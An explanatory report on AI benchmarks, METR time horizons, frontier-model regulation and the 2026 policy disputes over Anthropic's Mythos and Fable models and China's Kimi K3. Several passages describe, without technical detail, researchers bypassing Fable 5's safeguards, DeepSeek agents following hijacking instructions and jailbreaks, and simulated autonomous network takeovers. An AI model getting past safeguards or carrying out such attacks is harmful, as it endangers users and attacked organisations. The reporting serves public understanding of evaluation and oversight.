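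Over the following weekend, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US chart of free apps. Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending, and concluded that frontier AI might need far fewer chips. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping about $590 billion off its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 3.1%. Constellation Energy, which hoped to supply electricity to data centres, lost about a fifth of its value.

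That evening Trump told House Republicans in Florida that the release should be "a wake-up call for our industries". He also said cheaper methods were a positive development because American companies could spend less and get the same result. Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% on Tuesday but remained about 10% below Friday's close.

Nvidia's shares could fall 17% without investors being sure that the chip boom was over. Suppose they thought Nvidia would lose half its value if cheap training proved real. A 17% fall then implies that they raised the probability of this by 34 percentage points (0.34 × 50% = 17%). After Tuesday's recovery, the implied increase was about 19 points. The timing is harder to defend, because prices moved only when the news became popular, after the cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week.

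Investors' reading of the cost was mostly wrong because they compared V3's final training run with other companies' entire budgets. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so V3 was cheap but roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. Amodei had an interest in playing the result down, since Anthropic competed with DeepSeek and the same essay argued for limits on chip exports to China. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost only $294,000, which is also easy to misread because it excludes the cost of training V3.

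The prediction that demand for chips would fall also failed. Nvidia's shares were at a record high by June 2025, and in October it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had argued on the day of the crash that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. The growth in demand is consistent with that argument but doesn't prove it, since spending on AI was rising quickly anyway.

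The view that China was close behind has held up best. Amodei judged that V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Investors and journalists now follow METR's time-horizon chart more closely than any single benchmark. The Indian Express suggests, with slight exaggeration, that the chart is holding up the global stock market. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure to make benchmark scores meaningful in human terms.

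The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times that METR's paid professionals needed when they succeeded, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timing. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks suspicious successes for cheating and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a human needs for a task, the model's probability of success is

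p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where σ is the logistic function that CAISI also uses for its ability scores, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

The curve also gives horizons for higher success rates, and these are much shorter. If a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and β is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 5 hours 30 minutes and its 90% horizon is a little over 2 hours. At 98%, the minimum success rate for some work where errors are serious or hard to spot, the horizon is about 18 minutes. METR does not publish horizons at such high rates because it would need about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

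In November 2026, METR added harder and longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had already warned that its old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) noted that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

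Models did less well on work that requires judgement. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Common misreadings of the chart

The most common mistake is to treat a time horizon as the time an AI can work unattended. CodeSOTA's *Time Horizon*, for example, defines it as how long an agent can work before a person has to correct it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours measure how difficult a task is for a human, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a 27-hour horizon might therefore need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 27 hours, and it would fail at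 such tasks about half the time.

The 50% is also an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who gave it the same kind of task every week might therefore see it nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

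Readers also apply the figure to work that METR never tested. Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR's author estimated a horizon of about two minutes for Sonnet 4.5 making coffee in the real world. Even in software, the human times come from people new to the task. An employee who knows the code would often be faster, so a 27-hour horizon covers less than 27 hours of that employee's normal work.

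Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems doesn't show that a model can complete a long task. Doubling a model's time horizon also doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate, because a more capable agent may make more complicated mistakes that take people longer to fix.

Equal multiples on the chart can also represent unequal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

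The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR (2026) estimated in March that reasonable alternatives to its fitted curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, bringing the two much closer together. METR may also have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which could bias the trend, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

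Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are so artificial and the human sample is so small and biased. Flaws in the sample would affect the estimated hours more than the trend. If METR's professionals all took twice as long as typical ones, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would be the same.

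Forecasts depend heavily on that doubling time. In January 2026, METR's author stood by a trend of one doubling every six to seven months, which would put the horizon at 167 working hours, or one month of work, in 2030. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach that level in less than ten months, around September 2027. This newer forecast assumes that the recent pace will last and that the old and new tasks are comparable. Newsroom America confuses the two trends when it says the original chart already showed a doubling every four months.

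### The chart and real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures how well the company's agents do the daily work of its own researchers. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

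These figures put the 50% horizon for real research at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's highest figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from similar data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. There is good evidence that a gap exists. Real tasks depend on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and changing goals, while METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them.

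The evidence for slower growth is weaker. In OpenAI's March data, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success, while in the October data it cut them by a little over a third. Over the same period, the odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled. That is equivalent to the 50% horizon doubling every three to five months, about as fast as on METR's chart. But Naam looks at the 80% horizon, which can grow much more slowly when most of the improvement is on long tasks. Naam's number is more useful to someone who wants to hand work to an agent without checking it, and METR's is more useful to someone who can quickly spot and discard failures.

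### Surveys on speed and race framing

A Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025, a few months after the R1 shock, showed little sign that news of a rival's progress makes people want their own country to go faster. Asked to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

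Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how describing AI development as a race affects public opinion in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They told everyone that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave some people a short news article. One version urged the United States to stay ahead, another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and another appealed to common humanity. Only the warning about war had a clear effect, reducing average agreement with more spending on military AI by about a quarter. The article about staying ahead made no significant difference, perhaps because everyone had already read about the race.

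On average, people weakly agreed both with spending more on military AI and with cooperating with China, so many did not see the two as alternatives. The experiment took place four years before ChatGPT, and neither survey showed people an actual test result. The surveys are therefore better evidence about attitudes to an AI race in general than about how the public would respond to a particular benchmark score.

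## How regulators turn results into decisions

Before a test result can trigger a legal duty, someone has to choose the test, set a capability threshold and judge whether the model has reached it. Under the rules of the European Union, California and New York, developers do most of this themselves. In June 2026 the American federal government gave these tasks to its security agencies. The threshold is secret and participation is voluntary. Ten days after that decision, the government issued an order that forced two Anthropic models offline. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the danger.

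### One result under different rules

Suppose a new model takes over a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. In California, the developer compares this result with a threshold in a safety framework that it wrote. If the threshold is reliably breaking into well-defended networks, the model falls short, and the developer can release it with a summary of the assessment. In the EU, the developer also makes the first judgement, but it has to send its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office, which can run its own tests. Under the American executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model has reached a classified threshold, so the developer may never learn how close the model came.

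Whether the European and state rules apply depends on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. A developer can't get below these thresholds by testing its model badly. But computation is only a rough guide to ability. A small model trained on a stronger model's outputs could stay below the threshold and still be good at hacking.

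### What the European and state rules require

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI as one way to show that they meet the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
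| Who has the main duties | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers above the computation line with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California |
| What they must test | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Catastrophic risk, with thresholds the developer sets | Much the same as California |
| What they must publish | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | The safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as California |
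| Deadline for reporting incidents to the government | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can check | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model | The attorney general, who can sue | A new state office, and the attorney general, who can sue |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

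The European code regulates testing most closely. It requires elicitation at least as strong as a realistic attacker's, and usually requires outside evaluators. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. The AI Office receives a full report, but the public may see only a summary or nothing. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the American federal approach as light-touch compared with the EU's binding rules.

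SB 53 mainly enforces developers' own commitments. California can fine a developer that violates its published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no capability level at which a developer must withhold a model. A developer could make its threshold harder to reach, as Anthropic did with its biological threshold in 2026, and still comply by publishing the new text and its reasons for the change. No California agency is responsible for rerunning the tests.

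The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 exposed a gap in the incident rules. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the state laws did not cover it. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a realised catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. The European code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to regulators, so the public might not hear about a similar case there either.

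### Mythos Preview and the undefended network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it used a cyber defence programme called Project Glasswing to offer access to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic had not previously published a system card for a model it was not putting on general sale.

According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's decision to withhold the model did not stem from the requirements of its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remains low. It withheld the model largely because of its hacking ability, which was not on that list, an example of how thresholds that a company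 writes in advance can miss the ability that turns out to matter most.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each of these tasks tests one skill in isolation. To test whether a model can combine skills, UK AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

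Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Even a 30% rate would be useful to an attacker, who would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that companies often have. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

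The model's success rate of 3 in 10 is a lower bound for undefended networks. The model was still improving when it reached the budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a bigger budget would probably have raised its score, and a reader who treats 3 in 10 as its limit could underestimate it. The result doesn't set a lower bound for defended networks, where the model could do much worse, so assuming the same success rate against a bank could overestimate it.

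Mythos Preview failed UK AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves attacking an industrial control system. UK AISI warned that this did not show that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. UK AISI later tested a newer version, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

News outlets reported the caveats unevenly. CyberScoop noted that the newer results came from small, undefended networks. The Decoder ran a headline saying that Mythos was the first model to clear all of the British agency's cyberattack simulations. This was accurate, but there were only two simulations, and the headline didn't mention that they had no defenders.

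American officials were already planning a response. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that some wanted the government to get first access to new models, without the power to block their release. The same day, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* credits Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber with reshaping the administration's AI policy. The order that followed refers only to "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not distinguish between attacks on defended and undefended networks, though the classified benchmarks may.

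### Was the announcement hype?

Some people argued that Mythos Preview was not notably better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. UK AISI's results gave them some support, because GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in the first test. GPT-5.5 was publicly available, so withholding a model of about the same strength could look like a way to get attention. Anthropic also stood to gain from a reputation for building a model too powerful to sell.

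Epoch AI combined several cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI suggests that part of the disagreement about the two models arose because people confused two versions that were both called Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April. Glasswing partners received the stronger version, so anyone who compared GPT-5.5 with the early one would have underestimated the model the partners had.

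The Last Ones can't by itself show whether the April version was stronger. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times between them, the split would be at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower, which no other model had completed, and Epoch AI's broader index are better evidence that the April version was stronger. The sceptics have a better case about the size of the danger, because UK AISI's simulations could not show how the model would perform against an alert defender.

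Withholding the model would also help only for a limited time. If the trend continued, the typical frontier model would reach the same level by about November 2026. Project Glasswing therefore gave defenders months, at most, to repair their software before others had a similar tool.

### The order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave security agencies and the Treasury 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, its developer can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order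 rules out any mandatory licence.

Summaries of the order introduced errors within days. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* described covered models as the most powerful and energy-hungry available, and counted the government's 30-day period back from the public release. The order doesn't mention energy use, and its threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at everything else could be covered. The government's period comes before trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait considerably longer.

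An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, called the cut a "game changer" because companies could fit the review into their other preparations for a release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He also said the framework was meant for models with a real jump in hacking ability and would exempt minor new versions. The exemption would save work, but several minor versions could add up to a large jump without any one of them triggering a review.

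Critics disagreed about whether the order was too strong or too weak. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), pointed out that only the second half of the process, in which a developer hands over its model, is voluntary. The developer can't refuse the label or contest the benchmark behind it. Representative Don Beyer objected that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation, and that the order gave no clear guidance on what to do after finding a threat.

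Keeping benchmarks secret makes contamination less likely, because developers can't train their models on tasks they have never seen. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the testers used weak elicitation or chose a poor threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, which leaves no outside expert to catch a mistake. The paper proposes giving the assessment to government-sponsored research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

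The public may also have lost access to CAISI's findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd wrote in June about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing them (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). CAISI still published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so any such instruction did not cover every model.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June, one week after the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. Researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

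On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department has used this power fairly regularly for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner, including those living in the United States. The order predated the June framework, so no agreed threshold or review process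 governed the decision. Transformer reported that CAISI's own tests had little influence on it.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

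### Two readings of the same evidence

Both sides accepted that the researchers had got past a safeguard, but they disagreed about how much of the model's ability this exposed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relies largely on unnamed officials, says the method unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. If so, anyone who learned the method could have used a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public.

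Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as narrow. The company said the researchers had obtained only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. It also reported that the researchers had obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including the company's small Haiku 4.5.

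Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in the report gave an attacker little new, but weaker evidence that the method could not have produced anything worse. The method got past the safeguards, and the limited value of those results doesn't show what else it could have produced. To find the limit, testers would have to use the same method on tasks that only Mythos-level models can do. Anthropic said that the method exposed no such abilities, but its published account doesn't describe how thoroughly it looked. It also said that thousands of hours of testing before the launch had found no general way around the safeguards, which makes one less likely but doesn't rule it out.

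The officials' reading has the opposite weakness, because a way around a safeguard doesn't necessarily unlock everything the safeguard blocks. Anthropic had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests too, so that a small breach would unlock those first. The published evidence is consistent with a small breach. The government may have had better evidence, but it released none that would let outsiders judge.

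The dispute was partly about Anthropic's conduct. Officials told Fox Business that the company had brushed off their concerns and damaged their trust. A source close to Anthropic said that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. A slow or careless response would be a good reason to worry about future problems, but it would not change how dangerous this problem was.

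The case also shows how easily people confuse a model's ability with the strength of its safeguards. A capability evaluation of the underlying model would give much the same result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the danger from each also depends on its safeguards and on who can use it. A way around Fable 5's safeguards was not evidence about Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had most of the abilities in question. Yet the Commerce Department restricted both models, then cleared Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if officials considered who would have access, but restricting Mythos 5 at all would need another reason, such as concern about foreign users among the Glasswing partners.

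To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. This fixes a known weakness but doesn't show how many others remain. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI judged the old safeguards that strong, the case for taking the models offline looks weaker, but this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion. CIO Dive reports that a coalition of leading cybersecurity experts had also argued that less powerful models had the same problem.

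It isn't clear why the government lifted the restrictions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* could not establish which technical or policy changes satisfied the Commerce Department. Wingrove and Metz report that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and that Amodei's hands-off role in the talks helped reduce friction. Relations were already poor because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models.

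Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun work on a common scale for such findings. Anthropic's draft uses four measures: how far a method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily others could find the method. By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score low on the first measure. The two sides disagreed most about the second, which they could have tested directly.

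### How the government has carried out the order

OpenAI was the next company to face restrictions. In late June two White House offices asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied but said it would have preferred a different kind of release. CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. By 8 July the government had cleared the model for wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). This time testing came before the final decision, although the framework was still unfinished.

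On 3 August the White House said it had met its deadline for the framework, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials showed the final text to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so some of them now rely on memory.

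Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on the White House meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models, even though anyone can remove their safeguards, so it could cover a closed model but not an open-weight model with the same hacking score. An official review can do little about an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, which is a reason to test such models before release.

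The framework also calls for secure storage and detailed records of who uses a model during the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product. This reduces the risk of judging an early version that differs from the one customers get, as happened in the public argument over Mythos Preview, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and said that secret, voluntary rules were not good enough for such important technology, according to Fortune (2026). A White House official had already told Axios that the government doesn't have to share information just because it is unclassified. By September, companies still didn't know exactly which models counted. One source told Axios that the government's definition amounted to "you know what I mean". Developers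 therefore have to guess whether their next models need a review, and their guesses will depend on how cautious or hurried they are.

The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a newly released model passed the government's tests, failed them or was never tested.

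In the autumn the White House put more of the work back on the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord that Trump described as "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists internal controls, audits and evaluations by third parties among the accord's main promises.

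On 3 December, the companies that signed the AI accord met US administration officials to set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. A committee of each company's board is to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Because each company hires its own auditor, a strict auditor risks losing the client to a lenient one, much as in financial auditing.

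## How Washington reads Chinese results

American officials use published tests to judge how close Chinese AI is to American AI. On 30 September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Within eight days, one presidential adviser used it to warn that America could lose the AI race, then declared that America was still winning.

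### The DeepSeek comparison of 2025

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyberattack, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. DeepSeek did even worse on security. Agents built on its most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

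Lutnick's summary fits the cyber results much better than the knowledge results. In a table CAISI published in December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model 90.2%. OpenAI's gpt-oss, the only open-weight one of the four American models, scored below V3.1 on six of the table's eight tests, and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored below V3.1 on three. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers could not use GPT-5, so V3.1 was often the stronger choice.

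Lutnick also left out CAISI's cautions, quoted by MeriTalk, that its report does not assert any model's superiority "on any specific task or in general" and that its measurements have known limitations. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) points out that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, that same week. CAISI could hardly have tested it in time, but Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates" covers current models.

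News reports then misreported the cost comparison. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. Tom's Hardware applied the saving to American models in general, while MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek models cost 35% more. A $65 model is 35% cheaper than a $100 model, but the $100 model is 54% more expensive.

Lutnick added that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The security results support caution, but lower capability scores don't show that a foreign model is more dangerous to use. Lutnick did not mention that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, which suggests that many developers found a weaker model good enough.

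CAISI's December table came from its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The model narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest and only equalled V3.1 on Cybench. In its first month, it had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss in the same period. By the spring of 2026, American leaders were taking reassurance from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, including CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

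### Kimi K3's first two days

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives scores, in percent, that put it close to the two strongest American models on general sale:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
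| ProgramBench | Programming | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | Long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| BrowseComp | Research on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported at launch, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by scaling01's count. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed both models overall and that users would notice the difference. Gordon (2026) nevertheless reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Moonshot claimed to have "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third, behind the same two models. Its tests largely confirmed Moonshot's results, though K3 made things up more often than its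 predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

Moonshot tested the American models with their safeguards on. On SWE-Marathon, Fable 5's safeguards sent 35% of the tasks to an older fallback model, Opus 4.8, and Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable's score. The size of the effect is unclear, because Opus 4.8 scored 40% on its own, higher than Fable's score of 35%.

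K3's most widely quoted result came from Arena's front-end coding ranking, where visitors choose between web pages built by two models. K3 took first place within 24 hours. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives K3's rating as 1,678 and Fable 5's as 1,634, so visitors would prefer K3's page about 56% of the time. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

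Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by declaring that America's commanding lead in advanced AI was gone. It cited CAISI's April estimate of an eight-month lead and suggested that this lead "may have collapsed". But the April estimate came from CAISI's own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the evidence about K3 came from Arena. On the Artificial Analysis index, which scores both models, V4 Pro had been 2.2 months behind and K3 was about 1.5 months behind, an improvement of about three weeks. On Friday 17 July, CAISI (2026) published its estimate that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was about six months behind, though GLM-5.2 was weaker than K3.

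The Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4% that Friday. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone) describes K3 as adding to a selloff in technology shares that was already under way, so the model can't account for the whole fall. The fall was also less than half the size of the one that followed DeepSeek R1. Quartz (2026) reports that shares in Moonshot's Chinese competitors dropped sharply too. Investors who saw K3 only as a Chinese victory over America would have had little reason to sell those shares.

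### The case against regulation

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's science council, called K3's results "concerning" the same Friday. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* notes that Anthropic had proposed giving the government such a power five weeks earlier, and that Sacks had been recommending the same hands-off policy for years.

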